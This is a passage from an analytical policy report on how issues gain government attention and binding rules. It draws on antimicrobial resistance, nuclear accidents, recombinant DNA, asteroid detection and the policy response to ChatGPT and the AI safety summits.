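| Actor power | Unity among specialists, leaders, a guiding institution, public support | Divided specialists and no strong lead agency | One coalition with a well-known organisation behind it |
| Ideas | Agreement among supporters, and a description that persuades outsiders | Long disputes over remedies, and little success with political leaders | A shared demand for a ban and a memorable name |
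| Political context | Policy windows and the rules of international bodies | A UN goal on maternal health from 2000, but poor coordination between agencies | A forum in which any one state can block a treaty |
| Issue characteristics | Severity, reliable indicators, effective remedies | Very many deaths but poor counts, and remedies that need working hospitals | No agreed count of victims, and a ban that is hard to verify |

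Attention did not follow severity in these two cases. Leaders gave maternal deaths little priority even though they were numerous. Autonomous weapons had no agreed count of victims in 2013, yet they reached UN talks within months. Someone who had scored autonomous weapons that year might have predicted the talks from the first two rows and the lack of a treaty from the third.

Getting that prediction right would have required luck, because the framework doesn't weight its factors. Strong campaigners and a consensus rule have opposite effects, and an analyst has to guess which will prevail. With eleven factors and no weights, the framework is also as easy to fit to a known outcome as Kingdon's three streams.

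Maternal health is a weak test of the framework. Shiffman and Smith wrote that the initiative's twentieth anniversary, in 2007, was a chance to build momentum. In 2010 the G8 group of rich countries pledged $5 billion for the health of mothers and young children, but Shiffman and Smith had not forecast a date or an amount. Gill Walt and Lucy Gilson (2014) applied the framework to published studies of agenda setting, where the outcomes were already known. On this evidence, the framework is a useful checklist for describing an issue's weaknesses. A stronger test would score a group of issues in advance, including some that nobody was campaigning on, and later check which ones reached government agendas.

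### When experts disagree in public

Human Rights Watch's report met expert opposition within months. Michael Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the law of war, argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that existing law forbids both weapons that can't be aimed at a military target and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had gone further, suggesting that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. By December 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) had identified its critics' 16 main arguments and published a rebuttal of each.

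The rebuttals didn't end the dispute. In November 2026 Russia was still arguing that existing law governs autonomous technologies, as JURIST reports, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Expert disagreement gives governments that dislike a treaty a respectable argument against it. It is less clear whether the disagreement changed the outcome, since countries developing these weapons would have had military reasons to resist a ban even if every lawyer had supported one.

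Disagreement did not keep the issue off the agenda, plausibly because officials can hold a meeting where both sides speak without deciding which side is right, but they have to decide that before imposing a ban. Public disagreement may therefore delay a binding rule much more than it delays the first hearing, though one case can't establish this.

The subject of the disagreement probably matters too. Members of the Safe Motherhood Initiative agreed that women were dying and disagreed about what to ask governments to do, whereas specialists in AI consciousness disagree about whether AI systems can be harmed at all. The wider panel of AI risk experts in the MIT survey did not agree on which dangers matter most. By Haas's definition, they are therefore not yet one epistemic community, and an official who consulted them could choose the most convenient answer.

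## How numbers and wording made antimicrobial resistance a political issue

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. It causes harm slowly, without a single memorable disaster, because a death from a resistant infection looks much like any other death from infection. Experts warned of the danger in the 1940s, but international bodies gave it sustained attention only from the 1990s. In the meantime, campaigners and officials had to make their case with numbers and new descriptions of the problem.

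### An early warning and a narrow rule

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, was among the first to urge caution about it. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (11 December 1945), he warned about underdosing. "It is not difficult to make microbes resistant to penicillin in the laboratory", he said (quoted in ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics*). A weak dose kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the hardier ones to multiply.

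Britain legislated within two years. According to *SALE OF PENICILLIN*, a newspaper report of March 1947, the minister who introduced the Penicillin Bill in the House of Lords cited Fleming and said that a man might infect his wife and children with resistant germs. Under the resulting act, only doctors, dentists, vets and people acting under their direction could sell, supply or administer the drug, as a health minister later reminded Parliament (Hansard, 1951).

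Fear of resistance was not the only motive for controlling penicillin. One MP complained that a 1946 order had already made it an offence to ask a chemist for the drug without a prescription (Hansard, 1947). In a later debate that year, the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, said the government had used wartime powers to control penicillin while it was scarce, and no longer thought those powers appropriate. The prescription requirement already existed, so ministers only had to find a new legal basis for it.

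The 1947 act also defined the problem narrowly, as people dosing themselves. A problem definition settles what kind of problem something is, who caused it and which agency should deal with it. Doctors could still prescribe freely, and farmers soon had easier access to antibiotics than patients did. In 1953 Britain licensed antibiotic animal feeds for sale without a vet's prescription, according to *Pharming animals* (Kirchhelle, 2018), a history of antibiotics in food production.

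### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers wanted the feeds because small amounts of antibiotic made animals gain weight faster, as researchers at an American drug company had announced in 1949. By 1958, up to half of British pigs were eating antibiotics, according to one estimate. They received low doses over long periods, close to the conditions Fleming had described.

In 1960, data from Britain's public health laboratories on resistance on farms led the government to set up its first committee on the subject, the Netherthorpe Committee. Its 1962 report endorsed existing drug uses and recommended limits only on future drugs. That compromise came under attack two years later, when Ruth Harrison's bestseller *Animal Machines* condemned drug use and cruelty on factory farms.

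Scientists' understanding of the risk was also changing. Most experts had believed that bacteria passed resistance only to their own descendants, and that hospitals and farms could therefore control it by containing the resistant strain. Ephraim Anderson, a researcher at the public health laboratories, drew on Japanese work to show that bacteria also exchange small loops of DNA called plasmids. A plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs at once and can pass between species. A harmless microbe in a calf's gut could therefore pass resistance to one that causes typhoid. Anderson showed that such transfers had happened on British farms, and that a multi-resistant salmonella had then caused severe outbreaks of food poisoning.

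Under public pressure, the British government appointed the Swann Committee in 1968. In November 1969 the committee recommended that farmers should need a vet's prescription for any antibiotic important to human medicine. Critics objected that nobody had shown that farm use harmed people's health. Britain introduced the restrictions in 1971, followed by Switzerland in 1973 and members of the European Economic Community between 1973 and 1976.

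According to Kirchhelle, British farm use of antibiotics dipped briefly after the rules took effect and then rose, because farmers used more of the growth promoters that remained legal and vets prescribed more high-dose penicillin and tetracycline. By the mid-1970s, internal government studies showed that the partial ban had failed to reduce resistance. Officials kept recommending the policy to other countries and embargoed the studies, so nobody outside the government could use the evidence to put resistance back on the agenda.

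In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration tried three times between 1970 and 1979 to restrict penicillin and tetracycline in animal feed. Drug industry lobbyists demanded concrete proof of harm, and in 1979 Congress called for more research, which in effect stopped the agency from acting. Non-medicinal use of antibiotics, mostly in feed, had grown from 3,310 tonnes in 1970 to 5,580 in 1978.

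East Germany came close to proving that antibiotic use on farms spreads resistance to people. In 1983 its farms began giving pigs nourseothricin, an antibiotic to which microbiologists had found no transferable resistance. Over the next seven years microbiologists found such resistance in bacteria from pigs, then from farm workers, their families, other local people and finally patients with infections. The government did not change its policy. After reunification, Germany obtained a year's exemption from European rules to use up the remaining stock.

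Sweden went furthest, and its reform began with public pressure rather than a new scientific finding. In 1981 newspapers and the children's author Astrid Lindgren began calling for tighter rules, and farmers, worried about their image, themselves petitioned for a ban on all antibiotic growth promoters. The ban took effect in 1986. *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*, a case study of Sweden, reports that antibiotic sales fell substantially. Anyone could check this against the sales figures Sweden had published regularly since 1980.

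Danish figures had a similar effect in the 1990s. In 1993 doctors in Denmark used about 22 kilograms of vancomycin, an antibiotic they held in reserve, while farmers used 19,472 kilograms of a closely related drug, avoparcin, to fatten animals. After researchers found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in healthy pigs and poultry, Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995. Danish farmers' use of antibiotic growth promoters fell from about 116 tonnes in 1994 to 12 tonnes in 1999, although their use of antibiotics to treat disease rose for a time. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and the last antibiotic growth promoters by 2006. Mad cow disease had made European consumers and politicians more receptive to such bans.

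### From medical practice to security and the economy

International attention to resistance came in waves, which Overton, Fortané and colleagues (2021) traced in *Waves of attention* by collecting 248 policy documents on the subject for the period 1945 to 2020, nearly all from international bodies and the European Union. The first dates from 1955. Until the 1980s, the documents mostly described resistance as a problem of wasteful medical and farming practice in rich countries, which better habits and a few restrictions could correct. Campaigners such as the American scientist Stuart Levy tried to present it as a global danger, with limited success.

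The definition of the problem changed in the mid-1990s, when resistance came to look like the depletion of a scarce resource. Drug companies were producing few new antibiotics, and governments in rich countries had begun to worry about emerging infections as a security threat. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a global strategy on 11 September 2001, but bioterrorism and pandemic preparations soon took up the attention it might have received.

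A second change followed in 2008, when doctors in Sweden found a gene for resistance to carbapenems, another group of reserve antibiotics, in a patient who had recently been treated in New Delhi. Researchers named the gene's product after the city. It became a standard example in arguments that resistance in poorer countries endangered richer ones, which helped persuade donors to pay for monitoring abroad. But the name also angered prominent Indian politicians, who complained of stigma and blocked further research, and it antagonised a government whose cooperation the donors needed.

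In 2013 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, called resistance a "ticking time bomb". She lobbied to have it added to Britain's National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies as a threat comparable to major coastal flooding or a catastrophic terrorist attack. Described this way, resistance was a matter for emergency planners as well as doctors.

The prime minister's office defined antimicrobial resistance as an economic problem. In July 2014 David Cameron commissioned the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance, with joint support from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. He chose Jim O'Neill, a former Goldman Sachs economist with contacts well outside medicine, to chair it. In *FINAL WORD*, a column for a financial magazine, O'Neill argued that the problem needed much more attention from finance and development ministries. His final report, in 2016, estimated that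 global action would cost up to $40 billion over ten years, compared with $100 trillion in lost output by 2050 if governments did nothing.

Davies and O'Neill both fit Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur. Davies already held senior office and O'Neill had the prime minister's backing, advantages that Levy had lacked. Overton and colleagues add that Britain had its own reasons to promote the issue, including international prestige and the interests of its drug industry.

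### Building the estimate of 10 million deaths

The review's best-known claim, first published in 2014, was that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Two consultancies, RAND and KPMG, built separate models, and the famous number came from KPMG's. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth, in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), reconstructed how the model handled three common bacteria. In simplified form, the calculation was

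deaths = infections × share that are resistant × added risk of death.

To estimate the number of infections, KPMG started with bloodstream infections recorded by a European network of hospitals. Large specialist hospitals, which treat sicker patients, were much more likely to belong to the network than small ones, yet KPMG applied the network's infection rates to whole countries. For countries outside the network, it multiplied the European average by population.

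The measured share of infections that are resistant depends on which patients doctors test. Suppose a hospital has 100 infections, of which ten are resistant. If doctors test everyone, the measured share is 10 percent. If they test only the 20 patients who are not recovering, and these include all ten resistant cases, the share is 50 percent. Applying that share to all 100 infections gives an estimate of 50 resistant cases, five times the true number. De Kraker and colleagues thought that selective testing often leads to overestimates of resistance, especially in poorer countries, where doctors run fewer tests.

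KPMG then had to add infections elsewhere in the body, such as the lungs and urinary tract. It used ratios that an earlier European report had taken from two small studies. One, in Brooklyn, included twelve bloodstream infections with the relevant resistant bacterium, and the other, in Spain, included four. The added risk of death also came from the European report and ranged from 0.2 to 30 percent, depending on the bacterium and the site of infection. The report did not explain how those percentages were derived.

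The largest assumptions were about the future. The 10 million figure seems to come from a scenario in which the resistant share of infections rises by 40 percentage points almost at once and stays there until 2050, while the number of infections doubles. If 20 percent of a country's infections are resistant today, that share triples to 60 percent and deaths rise sixfold. If 5 percent are resistant today, deaths rise eighteenfold. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support any of the review's scenarios. The model also kept the risk of dying from each infection constant, although hospitals were getting better at keeping such patients alive.

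The review called its figures "broad brush estimates" and expected academics to improve on them. But it published the 10 million figure without a range of uncertainty, and newspapers and health agencies repeated it without the caveats. De Kraker and colleagues agreed that resistance was a serious problem that required urgent action, but they feared that unreliable numbers would weaken the case for action.

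Better estimates of the current toll came later. A 2022 study in *The Lancet*, covering 23 pathogens in 204 countries, estimated how many fewer people would have died if every resistant infection in 2019 had instead been treatable, a method described in *Recent approaches in computational modelling for controlling pathogen threats*. The estimate of 1.27 million deaths also came from a complex model, but it had a stated range of 0.91 to 1.71 million. A broader count, which includes all deaths in which resistance played some part, is about 4.9 million a year.

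O'Neill's review may well have understated the current toll of resistance while overstating its growth. It put current deaths at about 700,000 a year, a total that included malaria and HIV, according to *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations*. The *Lancet* figure is much higher, even though it covers only bacteria. A later *Lancet* projection, reported in EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026), gives 39.1 million deaths from 2025 to 2050, or about 1.5 million a year. If 10 million of those deaths occurred in 2050, that year alone would account for about a quarter of the total. The projection does not strictly refute the review, which described what could happen without further action, but it makes 10 million deaths in 2050 look very unlikely.

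### Whether the number helped

Overton and colleagues asked experts on antimicrobial resistance to rank the most influential reports since 1945. Seven of the eight who responded put O'Neill's final report in their top ten, and five included WHO's 2015 action plan. International activity also peaked in the years after O'Neill's estimate, when the subject reached the G7, the G20 and the UN General Assembly.

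The timing is only weak evidence that the number caused this. Davies had started her campaign before Cameron commissioned the review, and WHO's member states adopted their plan on 26 May 2015, a year before O'Neill finished. Cameron's backing might have brought in other governments even with a smaller number, or none. Still, "10 million a year" probably helped to win attention, because it gave finance ministers a reason to attend to a subject they could otherwise leave to health departments. Advice on prescribing habits seems unlikely to have done that. Critics feared that the number's weaknesses would discredit the cause, but there is little sign that they did.

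The projection for 2050 was far less useful for managing the problem than for drawing attention to it, because it cannot show whether last year's policy saved anyone. Swedish sales figures worked as an indicator because they appeared regularly, so a minister could see each year whether the ban was working. The projection's size may also have favoured new drugs over other remedies. Of the $8.2 billion that funders put into research and development on resistance from 2017, almost $3.4 billion went to industry and innovation. However, concern about the shortage of new drugs was much older than the review that produced the projection, so the projection can't fully explain this emphasis.

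### Pledges and results

WHO's 2015 plan asked each country to write its own plan and to monitor resistance. Governments reaffirmed that commitment at the UN meeting of September 2016. In 2024 they also pledged to cut deaths from resistance by 10 percent by 2030. These promises are political and not legally binding.

Governments have written far more plans for antimicrobial resistance than they have funded. In a survey completed by 183 countries and reported in WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 said they had a plan, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22 percent of countries said their plan had the necessary funding and was fully implemented, and only 36 percent had a national reference laboratory equipped to test for a chosen list of bacteria and fungi. Governments reported these figures themselves, so the true position could be worse.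 Fletcher's *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (2026) reports that a draft agreement for a ministerial meeting in Nigeria puts the share of adequately financed plans at about 10 percent.

Antibiotic use has fallen in some places. South Korean farms used over 1,500 tonnes in 2007 and under 1,000 in 2016, after the country restricted more than 45 feed additives. But Kirchhelle also reports that China banned colistin, another reserve drug, as a growth promoter at home after scientists found transferable resistance to it in Chinese pigs in 2015. Thousands of tonnes of Chinese colistin then went to India, Vietnam and South Korea. In human medicine, a study from August 2026 found persistent overuse in 72 percent of the countries and territories with data.

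Resistance has continued to grow. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* summarises a 2025 WHO report that found resistance had increased in more than 40 percent of the combinations of drug and bacterium that WHO tracked between 2018 and 2023. In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant. These figures are incomplete because 48 percent of countries did not report in 2023, and about half of those that did lacked reliable systems.

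In 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved an updated plan for the years to 2036, according to Salud y Fármacos' *La Asamblea Mundial de la Salud aprueba el Plan de Acción Mundial* (2026). The ministerial meeting opened in December 2026 after long delays. Four international organisations used the meeting to launch an independent scientific panel that governments had requested in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The panel is meant to advise governments on policy and investment but cannot make them follow its advice.

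### Why attention faded between peaks

The number of international reports peaked in 2017 and then fell, so the COVID-19 pandemic cannot have started the decline. Donors, including Britain, were cutting funding for work on resistance at about the same time, so the decline probably doesn't mean that governments had moved from writing reports to acting. Overton and colleagues suggest that climate change and nationalist politics had drawn attention away from resistance, much as bioterrorism did after 2001.

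They also blame the size of the problem. Officials who described resistance as a matter of failing drugs chose quick remedies, such as a partial ban or a new medicine, which did not work for long. Describing the whole problem meant that the remedy had to include clean water, hospitals, farming and the drug market, and policy stalled. Kirchhelle found that partial remedies also weakened public pressure in the 1970s, because it usually disappeared once a national problem seemed solved.

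Existing institutions were also poorly suited to dealing with resistance. Kirchhelle and Podolsky (2022), in *An Awkward Fit*, argue that international health rules grew out of efforts to control individual pathogens quickly. Resistance involves many microbes in people, animals and the environment, and there is no single outbreak that officials can declare over.

### The four dates

| Date | Britain | Worldwide |
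|---|---|---|
| First credible expert warning | 1945: Fleming's lecture | 1945: the same lecture |
| First official assessment | 1960: the Netherthorpe Committee begins work | 1955: first international report |
| First hearing or bill | 1947: Penicillin Bill | 2016: UN General Assembly meeting, the nearest equivalent |
| First binding rule | 1947: Penicillin Act | None by December 2026 |

By these dates, Britain's agenda lag and rule lag were both under two years, because a bill came long before any inquiry. But the 1947 act covered only one route to resistance. If we count instead to 1971, when the first limits on antibiotics in animal feed took effect, the rule lag is 26 years from Fleming's lecture, or 11 from the laboratory data of 1960. The worldwide agenda lag is ten years, and after 81 years there is still no binding worldwide rule. The count could also reasonably start before 1945,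 since doctors had already seen drug resistance between the world wars.

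## When accidents and demonstrations lead to government action

No single disaster drew everyone's attention to antimicrobial resistance, but many people who worry about AI expect one to draw attention to AI risk. They call it a "warning shot", an event bad enough to make a future danger seem real but short of a global catastrophe. Some accidents have led to new international law within months, while others, almost as frightening, changed little outside the country where they happened. Governments have also acted on a few dangers before anyone was hurt.

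### Which disasters get attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), gave it a narrower meaning that other researchers could apply consistently. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, breaks his definition into four parts. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The last part probably matters because an agency that hears of a problem before the public does has time to prepare its explanation. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

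Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), he listed five influences on the attention that follows a disaster: news coverage, damage and deaths, how widely people felt the effects, how many groups spoke up, and those groups' attitude to existing policy. He analysed testimony at congressional hearings to see what Congress was attending to. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of his work, *Thomas A. Birkland*, attention generally rose with news coverage and damage, but the politics that followed differed greatly between fields.

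The United States has had a national programme to reduce earthquake damage since 1977 but had no equivalent for windstorms until 2004. When witnesses at earthquake hearings discussed a particular earthquake, they talked mostly about relief for the victims. At other times they talked mostly about the national programme. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mostly about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane. Birkland attributes much of the difference to a large community of seismologists and engineers, who had their own professional bodies and an ally in Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. They could even make use of a foreign disaster, and Birkland traces two California laws of 1986 to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake.

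This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organised groups. Birkland points out that people dread earthquakes more than hurricanes because earthquakes come without warning. Engineers can strengthen a building against an earthquake, whereas protection from hurricanes often requires unpopular limits on where people may build. Past earthquakes may also have created the community that took advantage of later ones. And enough damage can partly make up for weak organisation. After Hurricane Andrew devastated southern Florida in 1992, the state tightened its building code and its enforcement.

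A disaster can also prompt legislators to pass a law that has already been drafted. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings in the United States also get intense attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they do not often change policy. When a subject already divides people, each side can use the event to promote its own account of the problem.

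Attention need not match harm. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of human cases of several infectious diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020 with how often the diseases were mentioned in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress. They estimated that eight extra cases of bird flu in a quarter were associated with about a third more entries in the *Record*. For SARS, a respiratory disease that spread in 2003, 685 extra cases were associated with only about a sixth more, and that estimate is statistically weak. Members of Congress were presumably reacting to what bird flu might do, since it had infected so few people. They may also have had other reasons to discuss it in quarters with more cases, which case counts can't rule out.

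For COVID-19, the model's coefficient was 0.706 for every 1.7 million extra cases, which DeLeo and colleagues read as a rise of almost 70 percent in entries. But models of this type normally use logarithms, in which case the coefficient would mean that entries, and so congressional attention, roughly doubled (e^0.706 ≈ 2). The pandemic had this effect without meeting most of Birkland's definition. It was not sudden, it affected the whole world, and health officials knew about it before the public did.

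### Three nuclear accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open, but the instruments indicated it was closed. The operators therefore did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

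The accident at Three Mile Island did negligible harm but led to a large response. The NRC required plants to report significant events immediately, overhauled operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It claims in its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* that no other single event has affected nuclear regulation as much. Birkland found that the accident had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill. Both could be right, because he was studying Congress, while the NRC could write many of its new rules under powers it already had. Other countries also revised their training and emergency plans in response, but they negotiated no treaty.

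The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Governments wanted a rule to prevent countries from concealing such accidents, and experts had already drafted most of one.

Four years earlier, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, had convened specialists who warned that an accident near a border could have serious effects in neighbouring countries. The agency then published *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The 1985 guidelines set out what a country should tell its neighbours about a release of radioactive material. Soviet and American experts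 helped write them, but no country had to follow them.

After Chernobyl, governments negotiated two treaties on nuclear accidents very quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) gives the timetable. On 21 May the agency's board ordered drafts of the two agreements, one on notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by consensus by 15 August. States adopted them on 26 September. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

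The drafters in Vienna seem to have reused much of the earlier work. The 1985 guidelines advised countries to report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and the treaty applies the same test in the same words. Both texts list much the same information to report, including the nature of the accident, the weather conditions needed to forecast where the material will go, and the results of monitoring. The treaty's main addition was to make this reporting obligatory.

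That obligation covers only accidents that threaten a country's neighbours, and reporting others is optional. *Cherobyl* (the spelling is the journal's), a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argued for an amendment to cover lesser incidents too. Neither treaty required anyone to build or run a safer reactor, and a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994. Even so, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) considers that Chernobyl decisively influenced two decades of nuclear law, including a 1988 protocol that linked two existing systems of liability for nuclear damage.

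In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. That September, the IAEA's member states endorsed an action plan that relied on voluntary measures. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to upgrade older plants, but in 2015 governments adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

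The response was much stronger within some countries. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Germany received almost no fallout, but decided within months of the accident to close all its reactors. It had a large, long-established anti-nuclear movement, as Birkland's theory would suggest, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

### Five proposed conditions

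Some writers on AI policy have used cases like these to propose five conditions under which a disaster leads to an international agreement: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a remedy is ready.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | The IAEA | The IAEA | The IAEA |
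| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Very little |
| Aligned politics | Little demand for a treaty | Both Cold War blocs took part | Disagreement over binding duties |
| Ready international remedy | No agreed draft | Guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Notification rules already in force |
| International result | Voluntary measures | Two treaties within months | Voluntary plan |

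All three accidents met the first two conditions, so those conditions can't explain why the results differed. Any of the other three could, since cross-border harm fits the pattern by itself, and so does a ready remedy. It is also much easier to judge whether politics were "aligned" once a treaty exists. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and three accidents can cover at most three of them.

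The bigger problem is that writers tend to choose famous disasters. Chernobyl is famous partly because so much followed from it, so a list of famous disasters will contain too many that led to action. Less familiar accidents suggest that harm across borders is not enough to make governments act. In October 1957, a few months after the IAEA was founded, a reactor fire at Windscale in England sent a radioactive cloud over parts of mainland Europe, but no notification treaty followed. In 1978 a reactor-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across northern Canada. States did not agree on principles for nuclear power in space until 1992, and those principles were not binding.

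No draft like the 1985 guidelines was ready when either of those accidents happened, which somewhat supports the condition about remedies. But the two accidents were chosen to make a point, so they are no better as evidence than three chosen for their fame. As with Shiffman and Smith's framework, a proper test would have to include cases that led to no government action.

### Action before anyone came to harm

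Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into bacteria, which then copied it as they multiplied. Some researchers feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

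In October 1974, the NIH set up a committee to advise it on the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, within three months of scientists publicly asking for one. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that precautions should match the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskiest permitted work would need a specially sealed laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their federal grants.

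The scientists who gave the warning were running the experiments themselves, so they could stop them immediately, and they also offered a remedy. The NIH already controlled the research funding, but it had no such power over private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own law that year. The arrangement would be hard to copy for AI because the leading developers do not depend on government research grants.

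The scientists also defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, and at Asilomar they largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Later experiments suggested that they had overestimated the danger, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979. If an expert warning turns out to be exaggerated, an agency's guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty, which many countries would have to agree to change.

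Governments also acted on asteroid impacts without waiting for a disaster, but they took much longer. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, so they concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. NASA held a workshop on the danger of impacts the following year. In 1992, after a request from the US House of Representatives, a NASA panel proposed a network of telescopes to find most of the large asteroids that could hit the Earth.

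Two years later, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year ahead, and telescopes around the world recorded the dark marks it left, some as wide as the Earth. That same week, a House committee voted to have NASA catalogue every asteroid and comet over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. But NASA did not set a formal goal until May 1998, when it committed to finding 90 percent of such asteroids within ten years. Another prompt had come that March, when astronomers announced that an asteroid might pass very close to the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later.

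The comet harmed nobody, so it was a demonstration rather than a disaster. It probably helped because it removed a reason for doubt, that such collisions belonged to the distant past. Astronomers could also put the danger in a form that officials could compare with other risks. Suppose an impact that kills a quarter of humanity happens once in 500,000 years. Each person's yearly chance of dying in one is then

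(1 ÷ 500,000) × (1 ÷ 4) = 1 in 2 million,

or about 1 in 30,000 over a life of 65 years. The remedy cost only a few million dollars a year, and no industry stood to lose from it.

| Date | Recombinant DNA, United States | Asteroid impacts, United States |
|---|---|---|
| First credible expert warning | 1974: letter by Berg and colleagues | 1980: the Alvarez group's paper |
| First official assessment | 1974: the NIH sets up its committee | 1981: NASA workshop |
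| First hearing or bill | 1975: Senate hearing | 1990: House request in a NASA funding bill |
| First binding rule | 1976: NIH guidelines, for laboratories it funded | 2005: law requiring a survey of smaller asteroids |

The agenda lag was at most about a year in both cases. The rule lag was two years for recombinant DNA and 25 for asteroids, although the asteroid survey was well under way before Congress required one. A binding rule may also fail to achieve its aim. The 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin.

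### ChatGPT as a demonstration

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. In some ways the release fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 did, because it was sudden and most officials discovered what the system could do at the same time as everyone else. But it caused no obvious disaster, and any future harm would not fall on one place or group. People could therefore connect it to whatever already worried them, including job losses, cheating at school, disinformation and human extinction.

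The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose to concentrate on the most extreme dangers. In November 2023 he hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models, and several other countries followed. Days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

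The release of ChatGPT was only one cause of this government action. GPT-4, a more capable model, came out in March 2023, and prominent researchers signed public warnings that spring. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were already discussing general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, when its popularity made them one of the main disputes in the negotiations. The resulting duties for companies that provide such models, which have applied since August 2025, are the clearest example of a binding rule that the release helped to shape.

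The governments that had drawn attention to the extreme dangers then became less interested in them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Paris summit the next month had "Action" in its title in place of "Safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. None of the four summits produced a binding agreement.

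The institutes survived, as Downs's account of public attention would predict, but their names and priorities changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security, though it still studies the control of advanced systems. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) found that most existing international efforts go no further than transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint. They blame competition between the United States and China more than a lack of foresight. The American government currently prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential details of its models.

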